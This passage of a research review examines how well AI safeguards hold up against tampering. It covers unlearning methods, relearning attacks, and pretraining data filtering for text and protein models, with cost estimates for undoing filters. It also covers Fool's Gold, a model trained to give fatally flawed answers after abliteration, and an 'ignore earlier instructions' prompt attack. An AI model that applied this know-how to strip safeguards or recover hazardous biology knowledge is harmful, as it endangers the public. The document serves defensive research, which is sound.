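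TRIAGE classes RMU as partly localized and a variant of it as mainly collateral damage, but these classes are uncertain because the error ranges for hazardous and related texts overlap for both methods. Ataee and Triantafillou also caution that a large change doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. An evaluator could check whether damage is inflating a relearning cost by also fine-tuning the model on an unrelated skill. If that also takes longer than it does for the original model, at least part of the extra cost comes from damage.

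### Wrong answers that pass for success

A measured cost can also be too low because the grader counts answers as successes even when they are useless to a misuser. Russinovich's Fool's Gold exploits this by training a model to behave normally at release but to give fluent, confident answers with a critical error once its refusals are removed. During training, the defender simulates abliteration and rewards the false answers only in that state, while separate terms in the training objective preserve the released model's refusals and ordinary answers.

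An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that training can make a behavior appear almost only after an attack. After training under simulated attack, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses before abliteration and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, the model produced the phrase in 78.31% of responses before abliteration and 0.14% after it.

Seven of the eight models that Russinovich tested met the criteria set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of these seven models' answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that a judge model rated fatal, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defense. A grader that checks only whether the model complied would count these flawed answers as successes, so the measured cost would be as low as for an undefended model. Such a grader would also count some undefended models'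 flawed answers as successes. The model with the smallest increase, 27 points, had a fatal flaw in at least 51% of its answers with the defense, so the rate without the defense was at least 24%.

A grader that checks for correctness can err the other way, making it look as if the knowledge is gone. Fool's Gold leaves the knowledge in place, and an attacker can recover some of it by asking repeatedly and combining the elements that the answers agree on. On the Qwen model, 64 answers per request yielded a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests. An attacker who could check each element of those answers would have reached 41.7%. The cost of a correct answer therefore depends on what the attacker can verify, which a count of attempts doesn't measure. It also depends on the method of attack, because the defense does nothing against jailbreaks of the released model, and anyone who has an undefended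 copy can ignore it.

### Does one kind of cost predict another?

If the cost of an attack on the weights predicted the cost of prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet, evaluators could run a short fine-tuning test instead of searching endlessly for prompts. Che and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 65 models, made up of eight checkpoints saved during training with each of eight unlearning methods, plus a public TAR model. They ran five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on each model and recorded how far its accuracy on the hazardous questions rose.

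Success with one prompt attack predicted success with another well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated less closely with prompt attacks and with each other. The best predictors among them were fairly mild: small disturbances to the model's internal activity, deleting the least important weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text. When the researchers used four other attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack on a model, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four included tampering attacks. Tampering attacks did not help to predict the success of the average prompt attack.

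Fine-tuning on biology papers gave something closer to an upper limit. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two such attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also took far less computation than the gradient-based prompt searches, which ran the model thousands of times. The paper reports that fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, although its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.

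The prediction was less reliable in harder tests. The UK AI Security Institute contributed a prompt attack that it kept secret from the researchers who had built the models. Correlations were weaker for this attack, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The prediction was weaker still when the questions changed to the institute's own test of dangerous biology, where most tampering results added little to what the models' ordinary scores already predicted.

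Che and colleagues tested jailbreaks on only nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between how often tampering succeeded and how often the five prompt attacks did. Tampering success did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, but tampering generally succeeded no more often than Cascade. The success rate of a small amount of fine-tuning is therefore not a safe upper limit for a strong prompt attack.

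The correlations also rest on little more than eight independent cases, despite covering 65 models, because the models all come from one original model and eight checkpoints from a single training run tend to resemble each other. The researchers used fixed budgets and compared how much each attack recovered, which is related to cost but doesn't show how much effort a given level of recovery would take.

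Even a reliable upper limit would be of little help in judging which defense makes prompt attacks difficult, since fine-tuning works against nearly every defense. The best tampering attacks raised accuracy to 66% on the circuit-broken model and 71% on the ELM model. The best prompt attacks raised it by 2 points on the circuit-broken model and 14 on the ELM model. The circuit-broken model was therefore much harder to attack with prompts alone, but the fine-tuning results barely show this.

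## How quickly does unlearned knowledge return?

Developers use unlearning to try to remove information that a trained model shouldn't have, such as private data, a copyrighted book or details of a dangerous technique. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without the relevant text. Developers can rarely afford to retrain, so they adjust the existing weights to approximate that model. Relearning tests how close they got: researchers fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how quickly the information returns.

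### Ways to make a model forget

Most methods need two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains knowledge to keep. Training lowers a combined loss,

$$\lambda_F L_F(\theta) + \lambda_R L_R(\theta)$$

where $L_F$ falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, $L_R$ falls as it gets better at the retain set, and the two constants set the balance.

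Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set to raise the model's prediction error there. The error has no upper limit, so the damage can spread to everything else. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used gradient ascent to make a 3-billion-weight model forget the answers to 100 questions about little-known historical events. Afterward, the model couldn't answer any of those questions or any of the ones whose answers it was supposed to keep. Gradient difference limits this damage by adding the retain term.

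Preference-style methods treat the forget text as the rejected answer in preference training. The best known, negative preference optimization (NPO), lowers the probability of that text relative to a frozen copy of the original model, with updates that shrink as the text becomes less likely. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) notes that such methods break down more gradually than gradient ascent but don't settle at a well-defined end point.

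RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, scrambles the model's internal activity instead. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested a version that lowers

$$\alpha_F\,\lVert h_\theta(x_F) - (h_0(x_F) + c\,u)\rVert^2 + \alpha_R\,\lVert h_\theta(x_R) - h_0(x_R)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_\theta$ are the activations at one layer before and after unlearning, $x_F$ and $x_R$ are texts from the forget and retain sets, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far training pushes the activations along $u$. On forget texts, this push acts like noise that keeps the model from using its stored knowledge. The second term keeps the activations on retain texts close to their original values.

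The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions, in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, cover knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, but not weapon designs themselves. After Dang and colleagues applied their version of RMU to the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr, its WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Its general knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. Both results are close to what perfect unlearning would produce, but they can't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it and can't access it.

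### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from an exact definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

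$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights should have come out no differently, apart from chance.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack:

1. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and divided them into five groups of 157.
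2. They unlearned all five groups, choosing a strength that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on the retain set.
3. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all, for six passes.
4. After each pass, they tested the model on the fifth group, which the fine-tuning had left out.
5. They repeated this with several learning rates and a second choice of held-out group, and reported the best setting.
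6. They gave the original model the same fine-tuning and test, to show how well a model that had never unlearned anything would do.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% for all three methods tested (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers). Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. The held-out facts still came back when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

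The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, so the model would have regained 81% of the original's improvement over guessing.

The researchers also tested made-up birthdays, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after the same retraining, so the facts were almost independent. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, close to what a model that never learned the birthdays would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallow and easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts make unlearning look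 more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

The experiment measures how much knowledge returns within a fixed budget. The published result is the best score from any of the six passes, so it doesn't show how many steps the knowledge took to return.

### Relearning from related text

An attacker may not have a sample of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether harmless text on the same subject could restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous material on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that the paragraphs contained no direct answers to the test questions. They then asked each model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a GPT-4 judge scored the replies from 1 to 10.

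| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92, so the models regained most of what they had lost. Part of the rise may be because the models became more fluent again. Gradient ascent can make a model write garbled text, which scores very low whatever the model knows, and fine-tuning on any normal prose should help with that.

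Their keyword tests avoid this problem because a model has to produce one specific name. In one test, the researchers made a model forget facts about invented authors, then fine-tuned it on text that never mentioned a particular book by each author. After brief unlearning, the model named the missing book more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made the book's name harder to recover, and success also fell after about 40 steps of relearning.

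A smaller experiment shows what the speed depends on. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark" a set number of times. They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". The table shows how often "Anthony Mark" came back.

| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
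|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The relearning text never contained "Mark" after "Anthony", so the link between the names must have survived unlearning. Unlearning had made both names unlikely, and raising the probability of one raised the other. A strong association returned within 17 steps, while the weakest had not returned at all. Relearning on lists of women's names brought the pair back 20% of the time, and relearning on gibberish did so 9% of the time. How easily a fact returns therefore depends on how well the model knew it and how closely the attacker's text relates to it, as well as on the unlearning method.

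### From one step to hundreds

Unlearned knowledge returned fastest in a very small model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a transformer with about 810,000 weights to recite a secret sentence, edited the weights to suppress it, and then fine-tuned the model on the secret itself. After an edit to the value weights, which determine what an attention layer passes on, it took one fine-tuning step for the model to give the secret a probability above 90%. After the other edits, it took two or three.

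The unedited model is listed at two steps, which would mean the edit made the secret easier to restore. That figure is hard to interpret because the unedited model already recited the secret and should have needed no steps. The comparison also lacks a model that never held the secret, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from old knowledge and how much from the ease of learning one short string. It does show that someone who already has the secret can easily train it back into any of the edited models. Fine-tuning on ordinary background text instead left the secret's probability below 0.3% for all 50 steps.

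Larger collections of text take longer to relearn. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, used NPO to remove a set of news articles from a model, then fine-tuned it on a random sample of those articles. Reversing the unlearning took more than 100 steps.

Singh and colleagues report the strongest resistance among these studies, for a method they call JensUn. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set, and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. The unusual part is the loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions and has an upper limit. If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability $q$, the total size of the loss's gradient at the model's output is

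$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

compared with $2(1-q)$ for the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At $q = 0.001$, these come to about 0.007 and 2. JensUn therefore starts with very small changes, and the model can train for a long time without losing its other abilities.

The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 600 steps, either on unrelated general knowledge or on the retain set, which covers topics close to the forgotten ones. They counted a fact as known if the model correctly answered at least one of many rewordings of a question about it. By that standard, the original model knew 76% of the facts.

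| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated facts | After neighboring topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 unlearning steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 unlearning steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Doubling unlearning from 200 to 400 steps made JensUn much more durable but hardly changed the results for the other three methods, so longer training alone does not explain JensUn's durability.

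RMU resisted relearning much better in Singh and colleagues' experiment than in Deeb and Roger's, perhaps because of the question format. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions, while Singh and colleagues used open questions. Hu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU soon relearned to answer multiple-choice questions but not to complete sentences. The attacks also differed, since Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on facts from the forget set.

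Singh and colleagues also tried an attack of that kind on JensUn. They fine-tuned the model on the unlearned facts from two of the five historical topics and tested it on the other three. It correctly answered 3 of the 60 held-out questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. With so few questions, the last result is compatible with true rates from about 8% to 26%, all far below the original 76%.

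This is good evidence that the facts had become hard to reach. But the researchers deliberately chose obscure events, and the model's confidence in these answers was much lower than in facts about celebrities. Weakly held knowledge may be easier to erase; the rarest name pair, for example, never came back. The researchers also tested JensUn on famous people, and more knowledge remained even before any relearning. They used only one learning rate to attack the historical facts, whereas Deeb and Roger searched over six, so a more careful attacker might recover more.

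### Does a flatter loss slow relearning?

Some methods try to make relearning slow by design. Yan and colleagues define the relearn margin as the smallest change to the unlearned weights that brings the knowledge back. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to widen this margin by training against the worst small change to the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} L_F(\theta + \delta)$$

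SAM, like the tamper-resistance defenses that train against small disturbances, offers no protection once an attack has moved the weights further than $\rho$. Protection isn't guaranteed even within that distance, because training only estimates the worst change from the gradient. An attacker can also cover the distance in fewer steps by taking larger ones.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) made unlearning significantly more robust to relearning and jailbreaks. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the idea to models that handle images as well as text.

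The combination of SAM and NPO performed poorly when other researchers tested it. When Singh and colleagues tried it on their historical facts, relearning raised accuracy from 15% to 58%. The model's ordinary answers were also so poor that a judge preferred them to the original model's only about 10% of the time. Singh and colleagues say they could not get the method to work on their data despite a small search over settings, so this may be a failure of tuning. Yan and colleagues had a similar problem, though. As unlearning continued, the model's knowledge of the books in the retain set fell almost to zero. Such damage may itself slow relearning, which would make the suppression look deeper than it is.

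### Copying the behavior into new weights

Another approach is to discard the old weights and use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. If the teacher has unlearned something, its outputs should no longer contain it, and a student that starts from random weights has no other way to learn it. Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that such students resisted relearning much better than their teachers. However, the developer has to train a whole model from scratch.

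Their cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The developer unlearns, adds random noise to the weights, and then repairs the result by distillation from the unlearned model. More noise erases more of what the old weights held but also takes more training to repair. To measure the trade-off, Lee and colleagues compare UNDO with a model trained from scratch on filtered data. If $P$ is performance on the forgotten task after relearning and $S$ is the number of training steps the developer needs, then

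$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}, \qquad \text{compute} = \frac{S_{\text{UNDO}}}{S_{\text{filtered}}}$$

Suppose an attack brings the ordinary unlearned model to 60%, the filtered model to 30% and the UNDO model to 40%. UNDO's robustness is then two-thirds. If UNDO took half as many steps as training the filtered model, it provided two-thirds of the possible protection with half the computation. If the compute ratio were above one, filtering the data and training again from scratch would take less computation than UNDO.

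Lee and colleagues varied the amount of noise from 0.1 to 0.8, and robustness rose with it. For unlearning a language, 0.2 was enough for a noticeable improvement, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. An ability that resists erasure therefore takes more effort from the developer. The robustness score compares performance after a given attack, so it doesn't directly measure how many more steps the attacker would need. Researchers can find that number by plotting performance at every step for all three models and noting the step where each crosses a threshold.

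A result from Rupa and Andy's small model suggests why the noise matters. They distilled a model that had memorized nine sequences toward a teacher that had never memorized any, without first damaging the student's weights. The student stopped reciting the sequences and predicted other text as well as the teacher did. But a probe could still distinguish memorized openings from similar ones with 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% in the teacher, so distillation had left a trace of the memorization in the student's weights. The probe shows only that the student processed those openings differently, and the rest of each sequence may not be recoverable.

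*DUET* (2026) instead uses distillation to train a student model to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter without being instructed to. The teacher is an ordinary model prompted to withhold that knowledge. When a prompt told the models to ignore earlier instructions, the teacher's score on the withheld material rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This tests only prompting, so it doesn't show how the student would respond to fine-tuning.

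### Removal or a harder path back

If fine-tuning a model on some unlearned facts also brings back other, independent ones, the model must have kept them. Deeb and Roger's experiment therefore shows that all three of their unlearning methods mostly hid pretrained knowledge. Singh and colleagues' test with unrelated facts shows the same for gradient difference and KL divergence.

A failure to recover the facts is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some would not expose the rest. They tested a related case by building a model that hid some birthdays while still answering questions about others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so their attack can undo fairly selective hiding. But this was one artificial model, and the low recovery from JensUn could still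 mean either that most of the facts are gone or that the attack failed to recover facts that remain.

Relearning on the forgotten text is weaker evidence of whether the text was removed, since the training may simply teach it again. The attacker would also need to already have the text the model is supposed to forget. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that their method, BLADE, weakens under this attack, although it held up well against prompts. They suggest this is because BLADE's training stops as soon as the forget text no longer appears in the model's outputs, which leaves no safety margin.

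The tests on invented authors also included a model trained without the relevant authors. In the smallest test, that model still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, because some are easy to guess. The model unlearned with BLADE gave them 0.002. This lower figure doesn't show better forgetting, because a model that had never read about these authors would give the answers a higher probability. BLADE trains the model to spread its predictions widely on the forget text, so the low probability is partly a learned response to that text.

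The best evidence of removal would be a relearning curve that matches that of a model trained without the knowledge, because an attacker would then gain nothing from what the unlearned model once knew. Lee and colleagues compare their student models against this standard, and among the methods here, the evidence for removal is strongest for distillation into fresh weights. Singh and colleagues have shown only that JensUn makes relearning harder. They could not make the same comparison for the historical facts they tested, because the model learned those facts in pretraining and they had no copy pretrained without them.

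## Do changes to pretraining raise the cost further?

Developers can also keep a model from learning a subject by removing the relevant text before pretraining. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering what it already knows, so we would expect fine-tuning to take longer. In these experiments, it took from 1.5 to more than 10 times as long as it did against safeguards added after pretraining. Even so, none of the fine-tuning attacks used much more than $100 of computation.

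### Leaving dangerous biology out

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text about dangerous biology in the training data and some without it. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more instructional and specialist material.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained enough key terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The second stage used a small classifier to score the flagged documents and removed those rated too risky. Together, the two stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

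The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. A weaker version did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where 5.0% of documents were removed. The researchers saw no loss of general ability with either version.

They measured the remaining knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than guessing on this test.

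For comparison, they applied two post-training safeguards to the unfiltered model. One was circuit breaking, and the other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behavior and trains the model against it. Before any tampering, filtering and the two safeguards looked about equally effective. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the harder test.

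The researchers fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 biology documents for two passes, totaling 305 million tokens and nearly 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards did.

A second attack used ordinary encyclopedia text. The circuit-broken models soon regained their knowledge of dangerous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since such text can't teach dangerous biology, this is good evidence that filtering had prevented the knowledge from forming and that circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

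O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted an attack of 10,000 steps, so this figure is a lower bound on the training needed to recover the lost performance. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, instead describe it as the amount needed. The curves from O'Brien and colleagues also average four fine-tuning runs, two of which used LoRA, so the most successful run may have recovered more performance than the curves show.

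Filtered models can still use information they never learned if it appears in the prompt, a weakness that fine-tuning tests don't show. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the matching abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this, and a model with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text. The researchers add that people who can find such text could read it themselves, so the model may not help them much.

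They also trained the models on versions of the documents that another model had rewritten to contain false biology. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

### A large multiple of a small cost

The computation for the whole attack is easy to estimate. At six operations per weight and token, it comes to

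$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Pretraining used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the attack would take about 10 hours on one H100, a common data-center chip, and cost about $42, assuming the chip runs at 34% of its top speed and rents for $4 an hour. Using the running time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, they estimate a cost of about $50.

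At the same rate, undoing a safeguard that fails after 300 steps costs a little over $1. Filtering therefore raises the attacker's cost more than thirtyfold, but only to about $40. The ratio is fair for comparing two safeguards, but an attacker's decision depends on the dollar amount.

The attack is cheap because the filtered model can already read, reason and follow an argument in general biology, so the attacker has to add only one subject. Training an equivalent model from scratch would cost about $75,000 at the same prices.

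However, O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data could become the bottleneck. They note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and suggest that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. If so, the data would cost about a thousand times as much as the computation. They also say that nobody knows how much data quality matters, so cheaper data might work almost as well.

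### Genome and protein models

Developers also filter the training data of biological sequence models, which learn from genomes or proteins instead of prose. Evo 2, for example, is an open-weight genome model whose developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this filtering holds up, using a set of tests called BioRiskEval.

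They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version on most species in a group of related viruses and tested it on a species they had held out. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on one H100, the model predicted the held-out species about as well as the harmless sequences from its original training. The effect was much weaker for more distantly related viruses. When they held out a whole genus, 1,000 steps reduced the model's perplexity by only about 20% in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

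Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the model ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Its average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 H100-hours. That approached the score of ESM-2, a protein model trained without such filtering, but ESM-2 is a different kind of model and, as they note, does relatively poorly on viral proteins. We can't tell how much ability the filter had removed, or how much of it came back, without an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against.

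Wei and colleagues got a similar correlation, 0.159, without fine-tuning, by fitting a linear probe to the model's internal activity. They conclude that the model held some of this knowledge despite the filter. But much of the result came from the 5,600 measured mutations they fitted the probe to, which weakens the evidence. A probe on a Llama text model, which had not trained on genome sequences, reached about two-thirds of the same score.

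Such an attack may also require less skill than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person with no expertise in biology who used a coding agent to undo Evo 2's filtering in one weekend.

Maiwald and colleagues supplied the missing reference model by pretraining versions of ESM-2 with and without viral proteins. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the protein entries. It made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and more so as model size increased, but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size.

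The table compares these results with those for the text model. The token counts for the protein models are estimates based on the published figures, as are all the costs except those for the largest protein model. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations.

| Filtered model | Fine-tuning tokens | ExaFLOPs | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 6.9 billion weights | 305 million | 13 | about $42 | still resisting |
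| Protein, 3 billion | 0.8–1.3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | fully recovered |
| Protein, 650 million | 1.1–1.2 billion | 4.1–4.6 | about $14–15 | fully recovered |
| Protein, 150 million | 0.3–0.5 billion | 0.3–0.4 | about $1 | fully recovered |

In October 2026, AISI summed up the protein study by calling filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". *Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet. The attacks in the two studies took similar amounts of fine-tuning. Restoring the largest protein model took at least as much computation as the entire attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and more than twice as many tokens. The verdicts differ because AISI compared the result with an attacker's budget, while *Deep Ignorance* compared its result with other safeguards.

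Larger protein models cost more to restore. They learned more from each fine-tuning step, but they also had more lost performance to recover. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would take roughly $5,000 to $8,000 of computing. This estimate is tentative because it extrapolates far beyond the tested sizes and the researchers trained each model only once.

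### Do text and sequences really differ?

The clearest difference between protein models and text models is access to data. Viral protein sequences are mostly in the public domain, and Maiwald and colleagues' estimate excludes the work of finding and sorting them. An attacker on a text model may need an expert to choose the documents. Controlling access to data could therefore protect both kinds of model, and the protein study gives some support for this. Filtering out one group of viral families had little effect on predictions for the others, so the models had depended on data from each family to predict it well.

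Filters are also more accurate for sequences than for text, because databases record which organism a protein comes from, while a text filter has to infer what a document is about. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A more accurate filter should make a model harder to restore, so this difference can't explain why the protein models recovered.

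Differences between the tests may explain more. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well a model predicts viral proteins, which can improve gradually with each related sequence in the training data. The WMDP questions test particular facts, and a model may be trained on a lot of biology text that doesn't contain the fact it needs. Related viruses also resemble each other closely, as the results for Evo 2 show, whereas knowing one fact often doesn't help a model infer another.

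The attacks also stopped at different points. The protein attacks continued until the models recovered, while the text attack ended after two passes through its data. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could continue the text attack until a filtered model performs as well as the unfiltered one. That would give a result directly comparable with the protein figures.

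### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents misses a paragraph on medicine in an article about something else, and such passages can be enough for a model to learn from. The language model GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from short passages in English documents. Partial removal is also common in practice. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by only 33%.

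*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens rather than whole documents. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tries to preserve the model's ability in biology. A small classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. With loss masking, the model still receives those tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also hides them from the model. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

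Their most striking figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model, which has 1.8 billion weights. To calculate it, they take the filtered model's prediction error on medical text and ask how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. If $C$ is the computation spent on the filtered model and $C_0$ is the computation for the matching unfiltered one, then

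$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0}$$

A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. Training computation varies by only about a factor of 100 across the models in the study, so the figure of 7,000 appears to be an extrapolation to well below the computation used for the smallest model.

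The slowdown measures how little the model learned about medicine in pretraining. To measure how much effort it takes to teach the subject later, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. They compared these models with one that had been made to unlearn medicine through RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity.

| Method, 1.8 billion weights | Compute slowdown | Relearning tokens, relative to RMU |
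|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | about 30× | 1.5× |
| Token filtering, loss masking | not stated | 3× |
| Token filtering, removal | over 7,000× | 13× |

Removing tokens made the model more than 200 times slower to learn medicine in pretraining than removing documents did, but the model needed only about nine times as many tokens to relearn it. Using the pretraining slowdown to estimate how much training an attacker would need would therefore give a figure that is far too high.

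Document filtering did much worse here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it outlasted the post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The filters may explain part of this. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford chose a threshold that balanced missed documents against wrongly removed ones. The tests for recovery also differed. Here the filtered model had to match an unfiltered model's error on medical papers, whereas in *Deep Ignorance* it had to answer questions about dangerous biology.

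Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less relearning as a share of their pretraining. This may still be consistent with the protein study, because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data. A smaller share of a larger total can still be more tokens, so the amount of training an attacker needs may increase with model size in both cases.

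### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering relies on labels to find the unwanted text, and labels are never perfect. Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the subject but confine that knowledge to a few reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. In their method, selective gradient masking, text labeled as belonging to the subject updates only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text known to be harmless, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabeled text updates all the weights as usual.

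The method still works well when some labels are missing, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, they tend to learn the subject even from unlabeled text. The researchers tested this by trying to confine Spanish to the reserved weights of a small bilingual model while leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from those tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. In models of 8 to 64 million weights, this leakage shrank as the models grew.

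They then trained a 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and removed biology. The strict filter in the table also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Relearning ended when the model predicted the text of biology articles as well as a model trained on the full dataset.

| Method | Relearning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 50 | 13 million |
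| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

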